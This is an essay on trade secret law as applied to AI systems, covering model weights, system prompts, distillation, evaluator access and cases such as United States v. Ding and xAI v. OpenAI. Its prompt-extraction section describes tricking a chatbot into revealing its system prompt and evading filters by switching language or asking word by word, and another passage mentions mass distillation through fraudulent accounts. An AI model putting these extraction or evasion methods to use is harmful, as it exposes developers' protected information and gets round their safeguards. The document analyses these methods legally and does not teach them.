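# Trade secret law, model weight security and outside evaluation of AI

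## What a trade secret is and which parts of an AI system can be one

Trade secret law lets a business sue people who steal, leak or misuse its confidential information. The business doesn't have to register the information or pay a fee, but it must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Companies that build AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, rely on this law to protect much of what they know. The secrecy requirement could affect the safety of their work. It may reward developers for guarding their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. It may also give developers a reason to keep out evaluators, the outside people and organisations that test models or check a developer's safety claims.

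### The legal definition

In the US, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gave trade secret owners the right to sue in federal court. The United States Code defines the key terms in *§1839. Definitions* (2021). Almost any business, scientific or technical information can qualify if it meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and courts have had to decide case by case what counts as reasonable. The information must also have actual or potential economic value because people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Before 2016, the test was whether the public at large knew it or could readily find it out. Under the current test, a training trick that every large AI laboratory knows does not qualify, even if nobody outside the field has heard of it.

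Owners can sue under state law too, often in the same case. Nearly every state has enacted some version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model statute with a definition very similar to the federal one. California, home to several of the largest AI developers, left "readily ascertainable" out of its version, so a defendant there has to argue as a defence that the information was readily ascertainable. New York never adopted the model act, and its courts use an older common-law test that covers information in continuous use in the business.

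Article 2 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) sets a three-part test for a trade secret: the information is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and the person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Secrecy is judged by what people who normally deal with that kind of information know. A particular combination can be secret even when its components are public, so a training method assembled from published techniques could be secret. American law also covers "compilations". Under the directive's preamble, it is enough for commercial value that losing the information would probably harm the holder's business interests or strategic position. The preamble also excludes the experience and skills that employees gain in ordinary work.

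### Misappropriation and reverse engineering

An owner can sue only for misappropriation, which takes two main forms in the US statute. The first is acquiring a secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that somebody got it by improper means, such as theft, bribery, misrepresentation, electronic espionage or breach of a duty of secrecy. The second is disclosing or using a secret without consent, either after getting it improperly or in breach of a duty to keep it confidential. An evaluator that steals nothing therefore still commits misappropriation if a developer shows it a secret training method in confidence and it publishes the method without permission.

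The claimant also has to show that the defendant itself acted wrongfully. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI after eight xAI employees left for OpenAI at about the same time. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026, writing that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI got a chance to amend its complaint but lost again in June because it had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take secrets, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reported. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a law firm commentary, adds that the court never reached the harder question of how to prove that a rival's finished model used a stolen method.

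Reverse engineering, which means testing a product or taking it apart to learn how it works, is lawful in both the US and the EU, and so is discovering the same information independently. Both are lawful because a trade secret gives its owner no monopoly over the information, only a claim against people who obtained or used it wrongly. The preamble to the EU directive justifies this on grounds of innovation and competition, but lets contracts forbid reverse engineering. AI developers commonly put such a ban in their terms of use.

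It is less clear whether such a ban changes anything under American trade secret law. In *OpenEvidence v. Pathway*, the law professor Camilla Hrdy (2025) notes that some courts treat a knowing breach of terms of use as improper means. But Hrdy doubts that mass-market terms which nobody negotiates put ordinary users under a duty of confidentiality.

### The candidate secrets

Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, lists many things an AI developer might claim as trade secrets, including weights, architecture, training data, system prompts, research ideas and even the fact that a company is pursuing a particular capability. These differ in how easily an outsider could learn them from the product, which affects whether they qualify.

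Weights are the clearest case of a trade secret in an AI system. Frontier weights fit the statutory definition comfortably, according to Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*. The leading American developers sell access to their best models over the internet, so customers send in text and get text back without access to the weights, which are a file of numbers. Outsiders can still imitate a model through distillation, in which a company puts many questions to someone else's model and trains its own on the answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of running more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Distillation produces a model that behaves somewhat like the original, but it does not give the copier the original's weights.

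Lawyers were slow to take this seriously. When Hrdy asked a panel at a trade secret conference in 2023 whether anyone could reverse engineer ChatGPT, several panellists laughed. No published decision yet settles whether distillation is lawful reverse engineering or misappropriation. The nearest precedent is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020). The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days, and a federal appeals court held that harvesting on that scale may be improper, even though anyone was free to look up a quote by hand. Beck Reed Riden thinks a court could easily extend that reasoning to distillation. A court could do so, but it is not obvious that a model's behaviour is a stored compilation, as an insurance database is.

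An outsider can learn little from a model's answers about its architecture (the design of the network) or its training recipe (the order of the stages, the mixture of data and the settings). As competition has grown, companies have become less willing to describe either one, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026). Both are more likely to leak through an employee who changes jobs, and it is then hard to separate the secret from the researcher's general skill.

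Training data is more exposed than developers used to claim. Researchers at Stony Brook, Carnegie Mellon and Columbia Law School further trained three commercial models on an innocent-looking task, expanding plot summaries into full passages. According to Beck Reed Riden, the models then reproduced as much as 85 to 90 percent of some copyrighted books that were not in the extra training data. An outsider can therefore sometimes show that a given text was in the training set. Much of the training text came from the public internet, so how the developer chose and filtered it is more plausibly a trade secret than the text itself.

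System prompts are the easiest part to extract. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user types anything. Users have often got models to repeat theirs. OpenEvidence, which runs a chatbot for doctors, called its system prompt a "crown jewel" and sued two competitors, Pathway Medical and Doximity, over attempts to get it. One query asked about an antibiotic and then told the chatbot to give its prompt. The defendants argued that something any member of the public could ask for is not secret. OpenEvidence then dropped its trade secret claim and kept its contract claims, which survived a motion to dismiss, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models*. The companies settled in October 2026 (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*), so the court never ruled on whether a prompt that a chatbot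 will recite can be a trade secret. Hrdy writes in *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (Written Description, 2025) that information anyone can easily extract by simple prompting has arguably not had reasonable protection.

The official comment to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act expressly covers the results of failed experiments. Knowing that an expensive idea doesn't work saves a competitor the cost of trying it, and nothing in the finished product reveals the failure. New York's continuous-use test fits these results poorly, because companies don't keep using a method that failed.

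Raw reasoning traces are the text that a model writes while working through a problem, before its final answer. OpenAI has hidden them from users since its first reasoning model in 2024, partly for competitive reasons, and shows summaries instead. They are valuable mostly for distillation, because a rival can train its own model on the steps as well as the answer. Claude's reasoning was among the targets in the distillation campaigns that Anthropic described. A developer will struggle to claim that traces are secret if it shows them in full to every customer. Withholding them strengthens the claim, but each trace is newly generated rather than stored know-how, and courts have not said whether a model's outputs can qualify as trade secrets.

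Outsiders can't see a developer's safety test methods, and the US statute explicitly covers "methods, techniques, processes, procedures". Hattingh imagines a new and highly efficient test that any competitor could copy once it knew the basic idea. A developer could lawfully withhold the whole procedure. The case for protecting safety test results is weaker. Publishing an embarrassing result may hurt the company, but the US definition requires the information's value to come from keeping it from people who could profit by it. The EU preamble's harm-based view of value gives developers more room to claim protection. Courts usually decide whether something is a trade secret only after somebody sues, so until then developers can treat nearly everything on the list as secret.

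### Why not patents or copyright

A patent is in some ways the stronger right, because it lasts twenty years and binds even people who make the same invention independently. But the applicant has to disclose the invention, and the patent office publishes most applications after 18 months. Many AI methods would not get a patent anyway. US courts refuse patents on abstract ideas, and in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025) a federal appeals court held that ordinary machine learning steps are abstract ideas even when applied to a new field. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision. Patent law, unlike trade secret law, also requires a human inventor. It is also hard to notice when a rival infringes a patent on something it does out of sight, a point Hrdy credits to a fellow lawyer, Ken Corsello.

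*Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era* quotes the Supreme Court's statement in *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974) that trade secret law "will encourage invention in areas where patent law does not reach." AI training methods are a good example. The protection can also last indefinitely if the owner keeps the secret, according to Ghiam and Pauling's *A Practical Guide to Protecting AI Models with Trade Secrets* (2025).

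Copyright covers the program code that engineers write, but Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that it probably does not protect weights, because copyright requires a human author and excludes anything purely functional. No human picks the individual numbers in the weights, which come from an automated process that people steer only at a high level. Courts do protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, but Henderson and Lemley respond that object code is a mechanical translation of something a programmer wrote, and weights are not.

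If they are right, trade secret law gives a developer its main property right in its weights, and it is doubtful how much protection contracts add. A developer would have little other legal protection if a court found its precautions inadequate.

Some developers deliberately give up trade secret protection for model weights by publishing them. Meta has released weights for its Llama models and OpenAI for a few of its own, and anyone can download and run them. Publication permanently ends the secrecy of those weights and of the architecture needed to run them, but the developer can still keep its training data, training methods and failed experiments secret. Outsiders can then test the model without asking permission.

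### Evaluators and levels of access

Outside evaluators have to ask the developer for access to a closed model. They may be companies, academic groups or government institutes, and the literature describes three levels of access that a developer can give them. The terms for these levels come from software testing, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) applies them to outside evaluators.

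Black-box access means sending inputs and seeing outputs, which is enough to give a model hard virology questions and score its answers. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model gave to each possible next word. An evaluator can use those in a program that searches for prompts likely to get past the model's refusals. White-box access means full access to weights and internals. It lets an evaluator use a deception probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity for signs that the model is stating something it represents as false. More access does not always improve results much. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites a comparison in which white-box deception probes only weakly outperformed black-box ones.

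Papers on AI evaluation categorize access in different ways. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), grey-box access covers logs, system prompts and records of what an AI agent did, but not the model's internals. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) adds "de facto white-box" access, which lets an evaluator run any test on the model but not copy its parameters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, for source code, training data and internal test results. According to that paper, outsiders currently often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion.

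Each level of access puts different secrets at risk. A black-box evaluator sees roughly what a customer sees, perhaps with the raw reasoning traces added. Full white-box access can give the evaluator the weights, but an evaluator who has the complete weights may still know nothing about the training recipe or the failed experiments. An evaluator who reads internal test reports may never have access to the weights.

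## What courts accept as reasonable measures

No statute lists the precautions a trade secret owner must take. Judges and juries consider what the secret was worth, which threats the owner could have foreseen, what more protection would have cost and what the owner actually did. Two appeals court decisions, from 1970 and 1991, explain most of the reasoning. Both applied state law, but courts still cite them, and the federal statute uses similar words.

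### Courts do not demand perfect security

In March 1969, two photographers flew over a chemical plant DuPont was building in Beaumont, Texas, and took sixteen pictures. DuPont had developed a secret, unpatented process for making methanol, and parts of it were visible from the air because the plant was unfinished. DuPont said an expert could work out the process from the photographs, which the photographers had already delivered to a client they refused to name. The photographers argued that they had done nothing wrong, since they had flown in public airspace, broken no aviation rule and owed DuPont no duty of confidence.

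In *du Pont v. Christopher* (1970), the federal appeals court for Texas ruled for DuPont. Judge Goldberg held that photographing DuPont's unfinished plant from the air was an improper means of getting its secret, even if the flight was legal. He wrote that a roof over the site would have been enormously expensive and would have prevented only "a school boy's trick". He accepted that owners might have to put up ordinary fences and roofs, but said that "an impenetrable fortress is an unreasonable requirement" and that owners need not guard against spying they could not have anticipated, detected or prevented.

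The court ruled early in the lawsuit, deciding only that DuPont had stated a valid claim, so DuPont's other precautions had not yet been tested at trial. The threats an owner can anticipate also change over time. A photographer in a light aircraft may have been hard to foresee in 1969, but anyone who builds a plant today knows about drones and satellite pictures. An AI developer would struggle to persuade a court that it could not have foreseen a phishing email or an engineer who copies files before leaving for a rival.

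In *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), the owner's precautions had obvious gaps. Rockwell made newspaper printing presses and kept its engineering drawings, including those showing how to manufacture replacement parts, in a vault. Authorised employees, mainly its 200 engineers, had to show identification to enter, and had to sign out and return each drawing. These employees and the outside machine shops that made some of the parts had signed confidentiality agreements. But the engineers and machine shops were free to make copies. The shops had agreed to return drawings when they finished an order, but Rockwell did not enforce this. It also let shops that had lost a bid keep the drawings in case they won the next one. Tens of thousands of copies were circulating outside the vault.

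Two former Rockwell employees went to work for DEV, a competitor. Rockwell had fired one of them after a security guard caught him taking drawings out of the plant. During the lawsuit, 100 of Rockwell's drawings turned up in DEV's possession. DEV said it had obtained them lawfully from customers or machine shops, but it could not show which ones. The trial judge still dismissed the case before trial, ruling that Rockwell had no trade secrets because it had not taken reasonable precautions.

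The appeals court in Chicago reversed. In his opinion, also in WIPO's collection, Judge Richard Posner treated precautions as a matter of costs and benefits and concluded that "perfect security is not optimum security". Rockwell could have done more, but the question was whether the extra security would have been worth more than it cost, counting lost work as well as guards and locks. If Rockwell had banned copying, a team of engineers would have had to share a single drawing, and the machine shops might not have been able to make the parts at all.

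### How the costs and benefits work

Posner's test can easily be written as a formula, though he did not write it as one. Suppose losing a secret would cost its owner V, and a new precaution would cut the yearly chance of losing it from p to q. The precaution is worth taking if its yearly cost, including the cost of disrupted work, is less than (p − q) × V.

In a hypothetical case, a secret is worth $10 million and a ban on copying would lower the yearly risk of a leak from 5 percent to 3 percent, saving an expected $200,000 a year. If the ban wastes 50 hours a year for each of 200 engineers, and an hour of an engineer's time costs $100, it costs $1 million a year, so a reasonable owner would not adopt it. If the secret is worth $1 billion, the same ban saves an expected $20 million a year and the owner should probably adopt it. Posner admitted that nobody can answer the question of whether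 a precaution is worth its cost as precisely as one can ask it. Still, the arithmetic shows why an owner with a very valuable secret should expect a court to demand stronger precautions.

Precautions also help the owner prove the rest of its case. If Rockwell had guarded the drawings well, DEV was less likely to have obtained them honestly, so a jury could infer theft without a witness. Spending on security also suggests that the secret had real value. Posner asked why courts should spend money protecting information that its owner made little effort to protect. If the owner had let the information become public, damages would be a windfall, because the defendant could have taken it lawfully.

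A jury usually decides whether an owner's precautions were reasonable, after hearing from people who know the industry. Posner wrote that a judge can settle the question without a trial only in an extreme case. An owner with patchy precautions therefore has a good chance of getting to trial, which gives the defendant a reason to settle. But an owner can't be certain in advance that it has done enough.

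### What owners offer as evidence

The law firm Fisher Phillips gives employers a fairly standard list of precautions in *Google Engineer Who Stole AI Trade Secrets Gets Guilty Verdict*. The first steps are to identify which information is secret, label it and limit who can open it. The firm also recommends confidentiality agreements, training, badges and cameras, encrypted servers, multi-factor authentication, and software that looks for unusual downloads. It advises employers to have departing employees certify that they have returned everything.

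Agreements are the cheapest of these and often the most important, because they create the duty of confidence that a departing employee might break, but they don't stop anyone from copying a file. Access limits reduce the number of people who could leak a secret and let the owner argue that only a few people could have been responsible. Encryption stops someone who steals a disk or intercepts a transfer from reading the data, but gives little protection against an engineer whose job requires the decrypted file. In an exit interview, the employer reminds the departing employee of the agreement, collects laptops and asks about personal accounts. A dishonest employee can lie, but will find it hard to claim later that nobody explained the rules.

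Owners sometimes lose on this point. In *Yellowfin Yachts v. Barker Boatworks* (2018), a federal appeals court rejected a boat builder's trade secret claim over customer information without a trial. The employee who took the information had refused to sign a confidentiality agreement. Yellowfin had let him keep customer details on his own phone and laptop, and didn't ask him to delete them when he left. These facts were close to Posner's extreme case. Companies with signed agreements, passwords and some control over access usually get further in court.

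Rockwell stamped the same confidentiality notice on drawings that held no secrets as on drawings that did. DEV suggested that a company that claims too much should lose protection for its real secrets. Posner rejected the idea because it would put owners on a "razor's edge." They would lose protection if they stamped everything, and a defendant would call them sloppy if they didn't. AI companies, which produce huge numbers of internal documents, can therefore over-label without losing protection for their real secrets. But a defendant can still use missing or inconsistent labels against the owner, as Google found in 2026.

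### The proposal to use a cybersecurity framework

Some trade secret lawyers would like courts to measure an owner's precautions against a published cybersecurity framework. They usually propose the Cybersecurity Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology issued in 2014 and revised in 2024. It sorts security work into six functions called govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. An organisation describes its current security under each function, sets a target based on the risks it faces, and plans how to close the gap.

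In a trade secret case, an expert witness would go through the same steps, checking whether the company knew where its secrets were and who was responsible for them, limited access, watched for unusual copying and had a plan for a theft. The expert would then compare the findings with the company's own target and with what similar companies do. This would give the jury firmer evidence than signed agreements. Using the framework would also show owners their weak points before a lawsuit. It covers detection and response too, which matter a great deal when the likely thief is an employee with a valid password.

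State legislatures have done something similar for personal data. A 2018 Ohio law gives businesses a defence to certain data breach lawsuits if their security program reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, and the federal framework is one of those the law lists. No comparable rule exists for trade secrets.

The proposal doesn't settle how much security is reasonable, though. The framework is voluntary and lets each organisation choose its own target, so a company could set a low target, meet it and call itself compliant. If juries came to treat the whole framework as a minimum, a small company might be held to too high a standard. Posner's cost-benefit test handles both cases better because it ties the precautions to the value of the secret. A framework is probably most useful for organising the evidence for that test.

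### United States v. Ding

Linwei Ding's prosecution is the best test so far of an AI company's precautions. Google hired Ding as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and May 2023, Ding copied internal documents into the Apple Notes program on a company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents totalling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News Service's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. The trial focused on 105 of them, which described Google's specialised AI chips, the machines that hold the chips, and the software that links thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training and running large models. The charges did not concern model weights.

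Ding was meanwhile starting a company in China, Zhisuan, and telling investors it could reproduce Google's computing platform. Google learned of this in late December 2023, locked Ding's laptop and searched the network records. It found the uploads about nineteen months after they began.

Prosecutors had to prove beyond reasonable doubt, a higher standard than in a civil suit, that the documents were trade secrets, and therefore that Google had taken reasonable measures. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes guards, cameras, badge readers, two-factor logins, and checks that identified each device before it could join the network. A data loss prevention system logged certain transfers, and other software alerted the security team if an employee badged in at one place and logged in from another. Google limited network access for staff who travelled to China.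 Employees signed confidentiality agreements and took security training, and prosecutors said that only those whose work related to the secrets could open them.

The defence attacked that last point in particular. Ding's lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents, and that some of the documents had no confidentiality notice. "They weren't labeling things correctly," the lawyer Grant Fondo said of Google, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). He added that no one seemed to know what the labelling system was. The defence also argued that Google had already published some of the information in patents, which would mean that information was not secret.

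Ding got around several of the precautions without much technical skill. Ding copied text into a notes program before uploading it, which helped the uploads escape immediate detection. On three days in December 2023, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China. When Google noticed some new uploads that month, Ding signed a statement that all copies of Google's information were gone and did not mention the earlier files. A cybersecurity expert could fairly call this a failure of detection, but the leak doesn't by itself prove that the precautions were unreasonable, because every trade secret case begins with a leak.

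On January 29, 2026, after three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted Ding on all fourteen counts, seven of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The defence had "hinged in large part" on whether the documents met the legal definition of a trade secret, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The jurors must have decided that Google's measures were reasonable for at least some of the documents.

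The jurors in Ding's trial may not have accepted most of the alleged secrets. The verdict form had them mark which documents they believed were stolen trade secrets. MLex's *Former Google AI engineer files reply in support of new trial* (2026) reports that, according to Ding's lawyers, the jury had not found 97 of the 112 alleged secrets proven, which leaves 15. Jurors give no reasons, so nobody outside the jury room knows whether they rejected the others because too many employees could open the documents, because patents had already disclosed the contents, or for some other reason. Fisher Phillips writes that the court considered Google's practices to be reasonable measures. If that claim rests on the verdict, it is slightly overstated, because a general verdict does not approve any particular precaution.

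The later rulings were about Ding's intentions. In June, Judge Vince Chhabria refused to acquit Ding on the theft counts or grant him a new trial on them. He called the evidence that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan "overwhelming", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). In August, he set aside the seven espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

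On September 1 he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered nearly $190,000 in restitution. He also imposed a fine, reported as $2,500 in Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) and as $25,000 in Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). If the appeal concerns Google's precautions, it could produce the first appellate opinion on what an AI company must do to protect its secrets. For now there is only a jury verdict, which other courts need not follow.

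### xAI v. OpenAI

xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI would have been dismissed however good xAI's precautions were. In February 2026, Judge Rita Lin accepted that xAI had alleged that two engineers who left for OpenAI, Xuechen Li and another named Fraiture, had moved xAI source code onto their personal devices. But she wrote that "there is no indication that OpenAI told or encouraged them to do so" (quoted in Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*). Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026) summarised the ruling as saying that the allegations might support a case against the engineers but not against OpenAI.

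In its amended complaint, xAI relied on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin found that xAI had not shown that Li disclosed any secrets in it. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she reasoned that asking a recruit to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. On June 15 she dismissed the case with prejudice, so xAI cannot file the same claims again. The Straits Times reported that she wrote that another attempt would be "futile".

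Lin's reported reasoning does not depend on how well xAI secured its code. Rockwell could point to 100 of its own drawings in a competitor's possession, and its precautions made theft the most likely explanation. xAI could show that files had left its systems but had nothing to connect them with OpenAI. Beck Reed Riden points out that xAI did not allege that OpenAI ever received or incorporated what the engineers took.

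xAI's lawyers had argued that they could not expect to have evidence of OpenAI's role until discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over documents. That is a real difficulty for any AI company that loses secrets to a rival. A stolen drawing is recognisable when somebody finds it, but a stolen training method disappears into a finished model. The owner's own logs can show what an employee copied. They can't show what a competitor did with it. For a claim against the competitor, better security helps mainly by stopping the theft in the first place.

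### Prompt extraction

OpenEvidence's suit against Pathway Medical and Doximity over its system prompt could have led to a more direct ruling on precautions, but OpenEvidence dropped its trade secret claims before the court ruled on them. It kept its contract claims, which did not depend on whether the prompt was reasonably protected. A company that sues for breach of its terms has to prove that the defendant agreed to them and broke them, but need not prove that the information was secret.

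The rule in *du Pont* fits prompt extraction quite well. Goldberg wrote that nobody may take a secret "through deviousness under circumstances in which countervailing defenses are not reasonably available." A query that opens with an ordinary medical question and then instructs the chatbot to reveal its prompt is plausibly devious. The company has not published the prompt, and it may have told the model to keep it private. The case for improper means is stronger if a competitor signs up under a false name, since the federal statute lists misrepresentation among those means.

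A company can defend against prompt extraction with a filter that blocks any answer repeating the prompt. It can also keep its most valuable know-how in software that the model never shows to users. Filters are imperfect, because a user can ask for the prompt in another language or one word at a time, but *du Pont* does not require perfect ones. A company that used no filter would be in a weak position, since such attacks were common knowledge by 2025 and it would be relying on its terms of use alone to protect something that the product gives out on request. Prompt extraction also closely resembles reverse engineering, which the statute expressly permits.

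### Distillation

Distillation raises the same legal questions with far more money at stake, because a company can use it to copy some of a rival model's abilities for much less than they cost to develop. Whether this is misappropriation depends on what the company took and how it got access.

The case for liability starts with unfairness. Goldberg wrote in *du Pont* that it is improper to gain knowledge of a process without spending the time and money to discover it, unless the owner discloses it voluntarily or fails to take reasonable precautions. A distiller saves much of that time and money. *Compulife*, the insurance quotes case, also helps the developer when the copying is massive. And a company that opens thousands of accounts under false identities, as Anthropic alleged three Chinese firms did, has arguably used misrepresentation, regardless of the terms of use.

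Posner's explanation of why the law allows reverse engineering gives developers another argument. He suggested that reverse engineering takes technical skill that society wants to encourage, and that people should have the right to take apart and study a product they have bought. The second reason applies poorly to customers of a closed AI model, who pay for a service that runs on the developer's computers rather than buying a copy of the model. The first still has some force, because choosing good questions and training a model on the answers is skilled work.

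The main difficulty for developers is identifying the secret, because the distiller obtains only answers that the developer sold to it, not the weights or the training recipe. Even in *du Pont*, which is about as favourable to owners as any decision on the subject, the court said that a competitor may examine a rival's products for "quality, components, and methods of manufacture". A developer could argue that the secret is the whole pattern of the model's behaviour, which no single customer sees, but a court may well decide that the developer disclosed that pattern voluntarily by selling access to anyone who pays.

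A broad rule against distillation would also affect outside evaluators who don't compete with the developer. An evaluator may send a model a hundred thousand questions through automated accounts and keep all the answers. The evaluator uses them to measure the model, not to train a rival, but the collection looks much the same as a distiller's. If courts held that collecting answers in bulk is improper in itself, evaluators would face some of the same legal risk as distillers. A rule that depended on whether the collector used false identities, or on what the collector did with the answers, would apply to fewer evaluators.

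The developer's precautions would matter a lot in such a case. A developer can verify who its customers are, cap the number of questions per account, hide the raw reasoning traces and look for groups of accounts that behave alike. These measures cost money and annoy honest customers, and Posner would weigh both drawbacks. A developer that took none of these measures after rivals' methods had become public could not easily argue that distillation was unforeseeable.

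A developer's trade secret claim is strongest against a company that lied to get access and then extracted something the developer had tried to hide, such as full reasoning traces. It is much weaker against an honest, paying customer who trains on ordinary answers, and there the developer would probably do better to sue for breach of contract. But a contract claim generally reaches only the party that accepted the terms, while trade secret law also reaches a third company that uses the material knowing that somebody obtained it improperly.

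### Model weights

No court has yet ruled on what precautions model weights require. Weights resemble Rockwell's drawings in that the developer has to copy them to use them. Each data centre that serves the model needs the weights, and so do many of the researchers who study or improve it. A court would not require the developer to forbid all copying, because that would stop the business.

A stolen Rockwell drawing, however, let a competitor make only one part of a printing press, while a complete copy of the weights lets a thief run the whole model. Under Posner's cost-benefit test, a frontier developer should therefore accept expensive and inconvenient restrictions even if they reduce the risk of theft only slightly. An expert witness could draw on the security levels that researchers have proposed specifically for weights. The developer would cite *du Pont* in reply and argue that nobody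 can reasonably expect a company to stop a foreign intelligence service. A jury would probably have to choose between these arguments, and since jurors don't explain their verdicts, other developers might learn little from the first verdict about how much security is enough.

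## Whether the rule makes model weights more secure

A developer that leaves its weights unguarded has no trade secret claim if somebody takes them, which gives developers a financial reason to protect their weights. Whether this makes frontier weights safer depends on how much the claim is worth and how much the developer would have spent on security anyway.

### No precautions, no remedy

A successful trade secret claim can bring damages and a court order that stops a competitor from using what it took. An owner that doesn't take reasonable measures to protect the secret gives up both, so spending on security preserves the right to sue as well as making theft less likely. Posner's test requires stronger measures for more valuable secrets, which should include frontier weights.

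The standard may also rise for AI companies in particular. In *Trade Secrets 2026*, Gershenson and Pope (2026), who are practising lawyers, think courts may come to expect companies with public-facing models to test those models against prompt extraction, log how people use them and record their response to any leak. They can imagine an arms race in which owners must keep improving their precautions. Their concern is that a company that over-invests in protection has less to spend on producing anything worth protecting.

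The rule probably has the most effect on cheap measures, such as confidentiality agreements, access lists and exit interviews. A start-up with no security staff may adopt these because its lawyer gives it a checklist. A frontier developer would probably keep its weights off open servers even if trade secret law did not exist.

### Lemley's reply

The law may also reduce security. Lemley (2008), in *The Surprising Virtues of Treating Trade Secrets as IP Rights*, argued that legal protection replaces some of the walls, guards and restrictions that companies would otherwise pay for. DuPont did not need to put a roof over its unfinished plant, because it could sue the people who photographed it. If the court had ruled for the photographers, other companies might have started covering their chemical plants during construction.

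Lemley's evidence comes largely from places and industries where the law gives secrets little protection. In a 1990 book, Robert Sherwood studied companies in Mexico and Brazil that could not rely on the courts. They built walls, hired armed guards, employed relatives over better-qualified strangers, and avoided contracting out production if it meant revealing a process. American cereal makers, who can't patent a new cereal, run their own machine shops to keep competitors from learning about upcoming products. These examples are suggestive, but they don't measure how much security the law replaces, and a company in a country with weak courts may also have other reasons to hire guards.

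Lemley regards the extra security as mostly wasteful. A company pays for physical protection whether or not anybody tries to steal the secret, but pays for a lawsuit only after a theft. Keeping a secret from employees and business partners also slows work on improving it. Lemley concedes in a footnote that one fence around many secrets might cost less than suing over each one. Frontier weights look more like that exception than like DuPont's plant. They concentrate a great deal of value in one kind of file, and no lawsuit can make them secret again once copies are circulating.

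If trade secret law is a substitute for security, it seems odd that the law requires any. Lemley answers that the secrecy requirement matches inventions to the right kind of protection. Anyone who buys a paper clip can see how it works, so its inventor should get a patent or nothing. The formula for Coca-Cola can stay hidden, and without legal protection its owner might spend too much on hiding it. The requirement limits trade secret law to cases like the formula. On this view, any extra security the requirement produces is incidental.

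### An illustration in numbers

The rule can lead the same company to make its model weights more or less secure, depending on how much security courts require. The following example uses invented figures, in millions of dollars.

Suppose that the theft of its weights would cost a developer 1,000, and that the yearly probability of theft is 0.2·exp(−s/20), where s is what it spends on security each year. With no security the probability is 20 percent, and roughly every additional 14 of spending halves it. The developer wants to minimise its spending plus its expected loss:

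s + 1,000 × 0.2·exp(−s/20) = s + 200·exp(−s/20)

It should keep spending until one more dollar of security prevents one dollar of expected loss. That happens when 10·exp(−s/20) = 1, which gives s = 20·ln 10, or about 46. The yearly chance of theft is then 2 percent.

Now suppose that a trade secret claim would recover 30 percent of the loss, but only if the developer's security spending had reached the legal threshold. A theft would then cost a developer that met the threshold 700 instead of 1,000, and the same calculation gives s = 20·ln 7, or about 39. If the threshold is 39 or lower, the developer cuts its security spending from 46 to 39. This cut is Lemley's effect, and it raises the chance of theft to 2.9 percent.

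With a threshold of 55, the developer can no longer spend 39 and still recover anything. Meeting the threshold costs it 64 in total, which is the 55 it spends plus an expected loss of about 9. Spending 46 and giving up any recovery would cost 66 in total, so it spends 55. With a threshold of 60, meeting the threshold would cost 67 in total, so the developer does better to give up any recovery and go back to spending 46.

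| Legal threshold | Security spending | Yearly chance of theft | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade secret law | 46 | 2.0% | 66 |
| 30 | 39 | 2.9% | 59 |
| 55 | 55 | 1.3% | 64 |
| 60 | 46 | 2.0% | 66 |

With these figures, only a threshold between about 46 and 59 makes the weights more secure than they would be without legal protection. Courts also don't announce the threshold in advance. A developer that thought thresholds of 30 and 55 equally likely would spend about 43, slightly less than it would without legal protection.

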